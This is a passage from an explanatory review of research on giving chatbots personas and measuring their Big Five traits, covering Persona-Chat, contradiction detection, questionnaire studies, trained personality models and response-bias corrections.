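The weights sᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for sentences that resemble the conversation. If the partner has just asked about music, the sentence about a favourite band gets most of the weight. The model then ranks possible replies by their similarity to q⁺.

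One of the reported scores was the share of trials in which a model picked the real next message out of 20 candidates.

| Model | No profile | Original profile | Rewritten profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching baseline | 0.214 | 0.410 | 0.207 |
| Profile memory network | 0.318 | 0.509 | 0.354 |

The rewritten profiles did not improve the word-matching baseline, and the memory network kept only about a fifth of the gain it had made with the original profiles. Much of the apparent skill at using a persona therefore came from words shared between the profile and the conversation, even though the researchers had stopped workers from copying whole lines. Trait prompts that repeat the words of a questionnaire have the same problem.

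Zhang and colleagues also had workers hold 100 conversations with each model and rate it from 1 to 5. The instructions for rating consistency gave one example of a failure, "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets". The best of the ranking models scored 3.36 without a profile and 3.44 with one, while human partners scored 4.36. Zhang and colleagues concluded that profiles made models more consistent, but individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

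In these conversations, using a profile made the model's character easier to recognise but did not clearly make it less contradictory. When workers had to choose between the model's profile and a random one, they were right 81% of the time if the model had used its profile and 59% if it had not.

### Detecting contradictions automatically

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, turned consistency into a task that a program could score. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. If a profile includes the sentence "I love country music", the reply "I really like country" is entailed, "How are you today?" is neutral, and "I hate country music" is a contradiction.

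Few inconsistencies in conversation are strict logical contradictions. For example, a person could be both a lawyer and a doctor. Welleck and colleagues therefore counted two utterances as contradictory if the same persona was unlikely to say both. One of their examples pairs looking forward to a basketball game with disliking sporting events. This definition also covers personality, because a very shy character is unlikely to say some of the things an outgoing one says.

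The labels were much narrower. Workers reduced each of the 10,832 profile sentences in Persona-Chat to a triple such as (I, have_pet, dog), and the researchers matched messages to these triples by their wording. Two sentences counted as entailment if they had the same triple, and as a contradiction if their triples had opposing relations, such as "like" and "dislike", or incompatible values, such as three sisters and four sisters. The incompatible values included opposite personality adjectives. A detector trained on these labels could therefore learn that sentences naming opposite traits conflict, but not that talking non-stop conflicts with being shy.

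The best detector agreed with the labels on 88% of test pairs. The researchers then used it to correct a chatbot that ranked candidate replies, moving a reply down the list if the detector flagged it as contradicting the profile. On test cases about possessions and pets, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the profile fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. In live conversations, the share that human judges marked as contradictory fell from 25% to 16%, after an adjustment for how strict each judge was. The judges marked only 35% of the corrected chatbot's replies as consistent with its persona, so about half neither fitted the profile nor conflicted with it.

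The method compares two sentences at a time, so it can miss contradictions that only appear when three are read together. For example, "I have one sibling", "My brother is a teacher" and "My sister lives in Spain" are compatible in pairs but not all together.

Later detectors are better, but they detect much the same thing. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) introduced a collection of contradictory dialogues, and detectors trained on it clearly outperformed those trained on earlier inference data. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model reads each new line and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with it.

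If consistency is just the absence of contradiction, a chatbot can get a perfect score by avoiding every question. *PICon* (2026), a method for interrogating chatbots about their personas, prevents this by taking the harmonic mean of a non-contradiction rate and a cooperativeness score. A chatbot with 1.0 for non-contradiction and 0.1 for cooperativeness would get only 0.18. However, a cooperative answer can still be purely factual.

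### PersonalityChat

Lotfi and colleagues added a separate specification of traits, which Persona-Chat lacked. They first asked ChatGPT for a "rough speculation" about each character's Big Five traits, because it tended to refuse when asked for anything firmer. For four of the five traits, the most common label was "no clues". On the 100 profiles that experts also labelled, ChatGPT's labels differed from the experts' on an average of 1.88 traits out of five, compared with 3.42 for random labels. One label was high and the other low on an average of only 0.13 traits per profile. The facts in a profile are therefore only loosely linked to traits.

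For each Persona-Chat conversation, the researchers then had ChatGPT write a new one from the same two profiles, with one to three high or low trait labels for one of the speakers. They drew these labels mostly from ChatGPT's guesses and filled any gaps at random. They instructed ChatGPT to show the traits indirectly, without having the speaker talk about them.

The main test used a smaller language model trained on these conversations. For each of 100 pairs of profiles, the researchers generated two conversations per trait, one with the chatbot's label set to high and one with it set to low. This produced 500 pairs of dialogues in which the profile stayed the same and only the trait label changed. Two annotators, one of them a psychology student, read each pair and decided in which dialogue the chatbot showed more of the trait.

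| Trait | Chose the "high" dialogue | Tie | Chose the "low" dialogue | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 66% | 18% | 16% | 0.56 |
| Conscientiousness | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.29 |
| Extraversion | 64% | 20% | 16% | 0.46 |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 14% | 14% | 0.49 |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 46% | 14% | 0.25 |

Kappa measures the annotators' agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The annotators usually saw the intended difference in openness, extraversion and agreeableness. They found conscientiousness and neuroticism hard to see and agreed much less about them. Yamamoto and Komatani (2026), in *Personality Expression in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, had similar trouble with neuroticism in text. Their neuroticism settings correlated only 0.14 with readers' ratings, compared with 0.47 for a combined setting of extraversion and openness.

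This is good evidence that a chatbot can keep the same profile and come across as a different personality. It is less informative about how large the differences would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose profiles with clues to at most two traits, and the annotators knew which trait to look for and compared only the two extremes. Some replies also used words that describe the trait. In a separate set of 7,825 replies, "anxious" appeared 48 times with the high-neuroticism label and twice with no label. A reader may therefore sometimes have recognised a word from the trait's definition rather than a way of behaving.

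### Two conversations from one profile

One of the published pairs of conversations, which the researchers picked by hand, uses the profile of a 45-year-old man who grew up on a farm and is a recovering alcoholic. With the high-extraversion label, the chatbot answers a question about what it does for fun by saying it likes concerts and new restaurants. With the low-extraversion label, it says it reads and watches films, and it says goodbye after three replies. Neither conversation mentions the farm or the drinking, so the pair barely tests whether the chatbot keeps to the profile.

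The left-hand column below contains the example profile that Zhang and colleagues showed their workers. The other columns contain lines from two imaginary chatbots, each of which mentions all five facts in the profile.

| Profile sentence | Outgoing chatbot | Withdrawn chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| I am a vegetarian. | "I'm vegetarian, and half my street comes round for my curry on Fridays!" | "I'm vegetarian. I usually eat at home." |
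| I like swimming. | "I love swimming! Our club has breakfast afterwards, you should come." | "I like swimming. The pool is empty at six." |
| My father used to work for Ford. | "My dad used to work for Ford, and I knew everyone on his shift!" | "My dad was at Ford. He's left now." |
| My favorite band is Maroon5. | "Maroon 5 are my favourites. I took ten friends to see them!" | "Maroon 5, mostly. On headphones." |
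| I got a new job last month, which is about advertising design. | "I started in advertising design last month and I've had lunch with the whole office. What do you do?" | "I started in advertising design last month. I haven't met many people there." |

Every line agrees with its profile sentence, so a perfect detector would give both chatbots five entailments and no contradictions. But most readers would rate the first chatbot much higher in extraversion. The friends, the club and the empty pool aren't in the profile, but they don't contradict it, so they don't lower either chatbot's score.

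If a single chatbot began in the first manner and ended in the second, comparing its lines with the profile would still reveal no conflict. Comparing them with its own earlier lines might reveal the contradiction between having lunch with the whole office and not having met many people there. It would not reveal that the chatbot's replies had become shorter, or that it had stopped using exclamation marks and asking questions. Those changes are better evidence that it was no longer outgoing.

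### Consistency scores and traits

In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a factual consistency score can detect personality traits. They paired each reply expressing a particular trait level, such as high agreeableness, with the correct label and with its opposite. AlignScore, a program that checks whether a claim agrees with a source text, scored a correct pairing higher than a wrong one only 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4, instructed to judge the fit with the persona, reached 99%. The replies clearly contained information about the trait, but AlignScore missed nearly all of it. The test is difficult for AlignScore because a label such as "high agreeableness" states no fact for a reply to contradict, but most Persona-Chat profiles state no fact about agreeableness either.

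Traits are harder to judge when the wrong options are closer to the right one. GPT-5.4's figure fell to about 78% when the wrong pairings involved a different trait instead of the opposite level of the same trait.

Simulated therapy clients show the same gap between facts and manner. In *MASC*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored such clients on how well they matched their profiles and how receptive they were to the counsellor. Clients that a model played from a structured profile matched it 79% of the time on their problem behaviour and 72% on their motivation. However, they were far too receptive, averaging 4.83 on a five-level scale, compared with 3.27 for real clients. Receptivity is the kind of tendency that a list of facts can leave out, though it is not one of the Big Five.

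A good consistency score shows that a chatbot can use the facts in its profile without contradicting them, at least in conversations of the length tested. This matters because a chatbot that says it has a dog in one reply and no pets in the next is hard to see as a character. If the profile names a trait, the score can also show that the chatbot doesn't openly deny having it. The Persona-Chat dataset has no trait scores, so researchers who later gave personality questionnaires to models with its profiles had to measure the traits themselves.

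Better contradiction detectors would not remove this limit, because people rarely contradict themselves, whatever their personality. *Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses the human conversations in Persona-Chat as a baseline for judging simulated ones. In those conversations, the rate at which speakers contradicted their profiles varied less than a quarter as much as a measure of how well each message followed from the one before. A trait score has to separate talkative people from quiet ones, and both can finish a conversation without contradicting their profiles.

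## Questionnaire studies: answers given in an assigned persona

The simplest way to get trait scores for a persona is to describe the persona in a prompt and ask a model to fill in a questionnaire. Caron and Srivastava tried an early form of this in 2022 on BERT and GPT-2, two language models that predate chatbots trained to follow instructions. They turned 50 Big Five items into sentences with a gap, such as "I am {blank} the life of the party", and had the model choose among "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". BERT can fill the gap directly, but GPT-2 only continues text, so they compared its probabilities for the five completed sentences.

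Instead of a persona, they put another questionnaire-style sentence before each item. "I am always the life of the party" should raise the extraversion score, and the same sentence with "never" should lower it. They assigned each context sentence an expected effect between −2 and 2. For each context item, they then correlated the expected effects with the actual changes in score across five adverbs, including "always" and "never". The mean correlation was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. The medians were much higher, 0.84 and 0.81, because a minority of items had strongly negative correlations. The models may have processed double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself" incorrectly.

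The items used for scoring included the context item, so a model could raise its correlation just by repeating "always". Caron and Srivastava therefore replaced the answer to that item with the one the model gave without context, and the mean correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40. They caution that these figures are not directly comparable with the uncorrected ones, since fewer answers can change after the correction. The remaining effect must come from other items on the same trait, so the models must associate different phrases with each other to at least some extent. In another experiment, they used people's descriptions of their own personalities as context, and the models' scores correlated up to 0.48 with those people's test scores.

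With chat models, researchers could state the persona as an instruction. PersonaLLM (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) assigned Big Five traits to models this way and collected their BFI answers and open-ended writing, according to *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026), a paper on controlling personality.

### Eighteen models and 1,250 simulated respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues ran the most thorough study of this kind. They released it as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, the newest being a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Six were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other twelve were also trained to follow instructions.

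The researchers combined 50 profiles, five lead-ins such as "Thinking about the statement", and five answer formats to make 1,250 simulated respondents. They used the same combinations for every questionnaire, so each respondent had a score on the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity. The questionnaires had 419 items in all, so each model gave 523,750 answers. For PaLM models, the researchers took the answer option with the highest probability. For the others, they used software that restricted the output to one of the options.

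All 50 profiles come from Persona-Chat. Most consist of facts. One character, for example, is a roofer who drives a lifted Chevy truck, played football in high school and always has a beer after work. Others state something close to a trait, such as "I'm usually very shy", "People notice how organized I am" or "I'm a happy person". The list also contains near-duplicates. Two profiles describe a widowed photographer in almost the same sentences, and two contain the same lines about someone named Tom who likes pizza.

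The table shows results for seven of the models. The convergent correlation is the correlation between matching scales of the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. The last column gives the average size of the correlations between scales for different traits.

| Model | Alpha, five IPIP-NEO scales | Convergent correlation | Correlation between different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
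| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Training to follow instructions made the clearest difference. All six base models had convergent correlations close to zero, regardless of size. Among the instruction-trained models, larger ones generally had higher correlations. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the convergence test but failed the discrimination test because its scores for different traits were too closely related.

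Personality scores mostly correlated with scores on related scales as they do in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. The conclusion in the published abstract is limited to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

### What a high alpha means in this design

If every item on a scale works equally well, Cronbach's alpha for these respondents simplifies to:

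α = kP / (kP + E)

Here k is the number of items, P is the variance between the prompts' average answers, and E is the remaining variance in individual answers. The formula doesn't include the model's average over all the prompts, so one model could average 2 for extraversion and another 4, and both could have the same alpha.

Respondents A to D in the earlier worked example could be four profiles given to a single model. Alpha would still be 0.93, but the model would average 4.67 out of 5 when speaking as A and 1.33 when speaking as D. If another model ignored its profiles and always answered as the same moderate extravert, apart from a little random noise, P and alpha would both be 0, so it would get a worse reliability score than the first model despite having a more constant personality.

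Similarly, one of the PaLM models gave the same answer to two items in all 1,250 prompts. The researchers had to remove both items before calculating reliability, because constant answers have no variance.

A high alpha is still evidence of a real ability. For 60 separate answers to agree on how outgoing the roofer is, the model had to draw compatible conclusions from his profile 60 times, which base models couldn't do. A high alpha therefore shows that the answers to one prompt are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting trait without the profile.

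A tendency of the model itself would show up in the averages instead. The median BFI score for agreeableness was 3.33 for the smallest Flan-PaLM model, 3.67 for the middle one and 3.89 for the largest. All three were given the same 50 profiles, so the profiles can't explain the difference. The models might differ in personality or only in answering habits, and studies of models without a persona try to separate the two.

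The number 1,250 also overstates the amount of evidence. Each profile appears 25 times with different wording, and Serapio-García and colleagues found that the wording made little difference. If the study has only about 50 independent respondents, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.94, so the result for the best models holds. But Mistral 7B Instruct's correlation of 0.28 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

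### Setting trait levels with adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues next added trait adjectives to the profiles. They started with 70 adjectives that psychologists had linked to the Big Five and expanded the list to 104, or 52 pairs of opposites. Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" gave each pair nine levels. A prompt for slightly low extraversion combined the Persona-Chat facts with seven qualified adjectives, including "a bit introverted", "a bit unenergetic" and "a bit silent".

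Over the nine levels, the median extraversion score of Flan-PaLM 540B rose from 1.07 to 4.98, nearly the whole length of the scale. GPT-4o had a similar range, from 1.02 to 4.90. Mistral 7B Instruct rose only from 2.32 to 3.10, so its "extremely" extraverted characters scored near the midpoint.

Prompts shifted trait scores less when they specified all five traits at once. The researchers used all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low levels, and compared each trait's median score when the prompt set it high with its median when set low. The average gap was 2.53 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, compared with 3.67 when they shaped one trait at a time, and 1.33 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, compared with 3.14. The effect of "extremely kind" on the agreeableness score thus depended a good deal on the rest of the prompt. Some of these combinations would also be rare in people, whose traits are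 weakly correlated.

The results show that large models can produce test scores that match the adjectives they are given, but the adjectives were not independent of the test. The researchers sorted the adjectives by the narrower traits that the IPIP-NEO measures, such as assertiveness and cheerfulness, and a psychometrician wrote more to fill gaps in coverage. The instructions and the questionnaire therefore covered much the same traits, even where they used different words.

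### From questionnaires to social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that the questionnaires could agree because a model brought the same answering habits to each of them. So they had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts, using the same 2,250 descriptions that had earlier set the level of one trait at a time. For each description, they asked most of the models 25 times for 20 posts, which gave up to 1.125 million posts per model. The program Apply Magic Sauce, trained on real people's status updates, estimated the supposed writer's Big Five traits from the posts.

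The prompts clearly affected the posts. One low-extraversion character hoped to get out of a birthday party because there would be too many people. The rank correlation between the intended trait level and the program's estimate ranged from 0.47 (openness with Flan-PaLM 540B) to 0.89 (agreeableness with GPT-4o). Questionnaire scores correlated 0.67 with the estimates on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that questionnaire scores predict how a model will behave in another task.

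This is better evidence than agreement between questionnaires, since writing a post is a different task from choosing a number. But the comparison with people is misleading because the prompts for the questionnaire and the posts contained the same adjectives, which ranged from one extreme to the other. The people in the earlier research were not given a level of extraversion to act out.

The shared adjectives could by themselves produce a high correlation between the questionnaire scores and the estimates from the posts. For extraversion in GPT-4o, the intended level had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the questionnaire score and 0.83 with the estimate from the posts. If the intended level were the only thing connecting the two measures, they would still correlate at roughly 0.98 × 0.83, or 0.81. To test whether the questionnaire adds any information, researchers would have to check whether,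 among characters with the same adjectives, those with higher scores also write more extraverted posts.

Some adjectives from the prompts also appeared in the posts, although Serapio-García and colleagues had hoped that the task would discourage copying. "Depressed" and "nervous", both on the list for high neuroticism, were among the most frequent words in the high-neuroticism posts of Flan-PaLM 540B. "Happy", on the list for low neuroticism, was frequent in the low-neuroticism posts. Low-openness characters expressed conservative political views, which the researchers suggest may reflect a bias in the training data. A simpler explanation is that the prompt for extremely low openness included the words "extremely socially conservative".

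Serapio-García said in an article from his college, St John's College, Cambridge (*‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*), that models "can reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user". "Mimic" describes the results well, but the experiments varied the prompt rather than the user.

### Agreement with opposite items and missing factors

Sühr and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion after testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They first gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning personas. After reversing the scores of reverse-keyed items, they subtracted the average for those items from the average for the others. A consistent respondent should get about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4.

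In a sample of just over a million people, the average was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5, significantly higher than expected from the human distribution. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not significantly high. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training on human feedback, if the people giving it prefer models that agree with them.

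They then assigned the models 100 personas from Persona-Chat and had them answer the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI. When people answer the BFI-2, factor analysis sorts the items into five clear groups, one for each trait, with reverse-keyed items loading with the opposite sign. None of the models' answers showed this pattern. GPT-4's answers partly separated reverse-keyed items from the rest, and the other two models' answers hardly did.

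The problem was not apparent from the alpha values. When the models saw each item separately, the average alpha was 0.85 for Llama 2, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.90 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues argue that these values are meaningless as measures of reliability when the answers don't fit the structure the test assumes. They conclude that the BFI-2 does not measure the same thing in language models as in people.

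People's answers also fit the simpler models poorly. On the comparative fit index, where 0.95 or more is acceptable, a model with all five factors scored at most 0.58 on GPT-4's answers and only 0.71 on people's answers to another Big Five questionnaire. When Sühr and colleagues analysed each trait separately with a single factor, the highest scores were 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people. People's answers to the BFI-2 fit much better when the analysis includes three sub-traits per trait and a general tendency to agree, but the software couldn't find a solution for that version with the language models' answers. Some of these failures may be due to the sample of 100 personas, which is small for such an analysis.

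### Personas built from demographic facts

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, compared two kinds of persona on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 150 Persona-Chat profiles and 1,000 profiles of real participants in a BBC personality survey, which included details such as age, sex, ethnic background, education, occupation, income and number of children. In each persona, the models answered 104 items covering the BFI and eight scales for emotion, aggression and creativity.

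With the Persona-Chat profiles, GPT-4 reached an alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 scales, and GPT-3.5 did so on all but extraversion (0.58) and verbal aggression (0.63). With the demographic profiles, GPT-4 reached 0.70 on only four scales and GPT-3.5 on three, and some alphas were between 0.10 and 0.50.

The demographic profiles came from real people, so the researchers could also compare the models' trait scores with those people's actual scores. The average difference was 0.63 points on the five-point scale for GPT-3.5 and 0.62 for GPT-4. It was larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious, less extraverted, less open or more neurotic. The models seemed to give many characters a pleasant, well-adjusted personality whether or not the real person had one.

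Petrov and colleagues conclude that the models failed to simulate people from demographic details. The differences from real scores support this, but they would be easier to judge if the study had compared them with the errors from guessing the population average for everyone. The low alphas are weaker evidence, because even a model that used demographic details perfectly could have a low alpha.

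Age and occupation are weak predictors of extraversion, as the researchers point out. A model that gives the typical answer for each profile will therefore give similar answers for most profiles, so P in the formula for alpha will be small. Suppose an eight-item scale has an E of 0.5. If P is also 0.5, alpha is 0.89. If demographic facts account for only a twentieth of that variance, P is 0.025 and alpha is 0.29, because the profiles contain little information about the trait.

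The same reasoning applies to the higher alphas for Persona-Chat profiles. As Petrov and colleagues also suggest, hobbies, habits and lines such as "I'm usually very shy" give a model more information about personality than census-style demographic details do. The alphas measure how strongly the profiles differ as the model interprets them, not whether it interprets them accurately.

### Why the studies disagree

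The three research groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest. All three found acceptable alphas for GPT-4 or GPT-4o with Persona-Chat profiles. Serapio-García and colleagues and Sühr and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Its average alpha was 0.89 in the first study and 0.85 in the second, when it received each item separately. The groups disagree mainly about what else a valid test needs.

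Sühr and colleagues require the answers to form five factors, as people's answers do. Serapio-García and colleagues argue that factor analysis is unsuitable for their data, because 50 repeated profiles provide too little individual variation, and unnecessary if a scale is reliable and correlates as expected with other scales. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of items belonged to the expected factor, but for two other instruction-trained models, fewer than 45% did. The ordinary extraversion score correlated only 0.19 with the extraversion factor for the large Llama 2 chat model, and only 0.41 even for GPT-4o. Their data therefore contain some of the irregularity that Sühr and colleagues found.

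Answers can form consistent scales without forming five factors. If a model sorted characters mainly into pleasant and unpleasant ones, it would rate the pleasant ones as outgoing, kind, organised, calm and curious, and the unpleasant ones as the opposite. Each scale would have a high alpha, and extraversion on one questionnaire would match extraversion on another, but all five scales would measure nearly the same thing. The models distinguished between traits more than this, since their convergent correlations exceeded the correlations between different traits. But their answers partly followed this pattern. Petrov and colleagues found much higher correlations between traits in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Persona-Chat profiles than in people. In their factor analysis, GPT-4 came close to the human pattern except on neuroticism.

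The length of the questionnaire explains some of the difference in alphas. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait and the BFI-2 has 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average alpha of 0.93 on the IPIP-NEO. Cutting those scales to 12 items would lower alpha to about 0.71, according to the standard formula for the reliability of an average. Sühr and colleagues found 0.70 for an earlier version of GPT-3.5. They suggested that the difference might be due to test length, or that PaLM might be better at simulating a range of people. A special advantage for PaLM is unlikely, because later results for GPT-4o match those for the best PaLM model.

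How answers are collected may matter too. Sühr and colleagues limited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a single token (a word or piece of a word) and counted any invalid reply as a 3, the midpoint. In their own trials, Petrov and colleagues got an overwhelming share of 3s when they accepted only replies that began with a digit. They instead let the models write a sentence or more and took the first digit in it. A surplus of 3s reduces the differences between personas and could blur the factors, but it wouldn't explain why models agree with opposite statements.

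The right standard depends on the claim. A developer can check whether "extremely organized" changed a model's answers in the intended direction without finding five factors in them. But a social scientist who wants to use simulated characters in place of people needs something like the five factors, because the scores would otherwise mean something different from human scores. On that point, Sühr and colleagues have the stronger case for the models they tested.

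### Training a persona into a model

Personas can also be assigned without prompts. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that many trait prompts come from the same questionnaires that researchers later use as tests. They add that a line such as "You are the life of the party" makes little sense for a model, which doesn't go to parties. They wanted models to learn from how people with different personalities write.

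They trained five models, one per trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts and the Big Five scores of the people who wrote them, so that each model could write like people with high or low scores on its trait. They used these models to steer another model's replies in 10,000 everyday scenarios, at high and low levels of each trait, which produced 100,000 short dialogues. For instance, when one speaker suggests getting snacks, a reply with high openness is enthusiastic, and one with low openness asks to stick to the plan.

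Models trained on these dialogues outperformed prompted ones on both the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, and the correlations between their traits were closer to those in people. This is a fairer test than repeating questionnaire items in a prompt, because the training material was conversation. In a separate check of writing style, a classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80% of posts from the trained models and 59% of posts from a prompted GPT-4o-mini. This result is less convincing because the classifier had learned from the same collection of Facebook posts as the trained models, so its scores may partly reflect similarity to that collection.

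*FATE-5*, released in October 2026, trains for particular trait levels, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A small network converts the five target levels into 64 "soft" tokens, which are lists of numbers placed before the text in place of words. Cho and colleagues trained the network on about 46,000 conversational examples, including BIG5-CHAT dialogues and Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores, and on questionnaire answers they calculated from the target levels. For example, a target of 75 for extraversion requires a 4 on an ordinary extraversion item and a 2 on a reverse-keyed one. A second stage of training makes the replies more natural.

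Cho and colleagues tested the result on two questionnaires they had kept out of training and in conversations between two chatbots with different profiles. For each method, people read 50 of the conversations and judged which chatbot showed more of a given trait. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

| Method | Questionnaire error (0–100 scale) | Correct trait judgements | Naturalness (0–100) |
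|---|---|---|---|
| Target scores stated in the prompt | 20.7 | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 28.8 | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter (trained add-on) | 28.8 | 71.2% | 53.6 |
| DPG (trained add-on) | 28.5 | 69.9% | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Guessing 50 for every trait would give an expected questionnaire error of 28.9. FATE-5 halved the error of plain prompting, but PsychAdapter and DPG, which learned from the same conversations without the questionnaire answers, did no better than guessing. Both also had larger errors than prompting on the two other models that Cho and colleagues tested. Training alone therefore does not make the scores accurate. Most of FATE-5's advantage probably comes from practice at filling in questionnaires, even though the test questionnaires were new to the model. One of them, the BFI-2, is a revision of the BFI, which was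 part of the training.

The advantage was much smaller in conversation. People judged the trait correctly 5.4 percentage points more often with FATE-5 than with prompting, but with 50 conversations that difference could easily be chance. They found the prompted chatbots more natural. The difference was larger when three language models acted as judges, 75.3% against 63.7%.

The gap between the two kinds of test is especially clear with steering. People recognised the trait in the steered chatbots' conversations nearly 79% of the time, but the chatbots' questionnaire answers were about as far from the target as guesses would be. A chatbot can thus seem more extraverted without reporting the intended level of extraversion. In other cases, a persona changes a chatbot's answers but not its behaviour.

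In FATE-5, however, learning what a profile implies for questionnaire items seems to have helped the system express that profile in conversation. When Cho and colleagues left the questionnaire answers out of training, the language-model judges' accuracy on the conversations dropped from 75.3% to 51.3%, about the level of guessing. The traits still depend on the five numbers that a developer supplies, so the same trained model scores differently when given different numbers.

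## Questionnaire studies: answers given by the model without a persona

In the persona studies, most of the variation in trait scores came from the descriptions researchers supplied. Without a description, a model answers as its default persona, an assistant character. If this character has a stable personality, questionnaires should be able to measure it, and differences in scores between models should come from how the models respond to what the items mean.

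Studies without personas usually count each model as one respondent, so they need dozens of models, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues created 1,250 respondents from a single model. Researchers use "without a persona" to mean different things. Some show a model only the item and the answer scale, some tell it to act as a survey respondent, and some tell it to answer as an AI system.

Early doubts about such tests concerned the wording of the prompt. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) compared three prompts that different research groups had used to give models personality tests. The prompts asked for the same thing, so a robust test should have given similar scores with all three, but every model's scores differed considerably on almost every trait. This shows that the scores are sensitive to prompt wording, but it doesn't identify what determines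 them.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, propose that two things can make a respondent's answers systematic. One is the trait that the scale is meant to measure, and the other is a response bias towards one end of the scale. They describe respondent i's answer to item j as:

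xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The respondent's trait level is θᵢ, and εᵢⱼ is random error. The bias bᵢ is positive for a tendency to agree and negative for a tendency to disagree.

Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any reversal of scores. On average, F equals θ + b and R equals 2m − θ + b. A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, whereas a higher bias raises both. Solving for the two unknowns gives the estimators:

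trait = m + ½(F − R)

bias = ½(F + R) − m

Two invented respondents show how this works on a five-point extraversion scale.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items only | Score from reverse-keyed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Q | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The two respondents agree equally strongly with statements such as "I am talkative", so a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would make them look equally extraverted. But P also agrees with statements such as "I am quiet", so the equations give P a trait level near the midpoint and a strong tendency to agree. A questionnaire with only reverse-keyed items would make P look like an introvert, because the scorer would subtract 3.8 from 6 and get 2.2. Q would get the same score on both questionnaires.

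### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models trained to follow instructions, and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. Of these models, 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation, worded as it was for people, and told the model to act as a respondent and reply only with one of the valid answers. The questionnaire is well suited to this analysis because between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

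They then calculated the correlation between F and R across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with the forward-keyed items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. It is positive if respondents differ mainly in bias.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
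| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that answered all 300 items with the same number. In the other models, the pattern is only slightly weaker.

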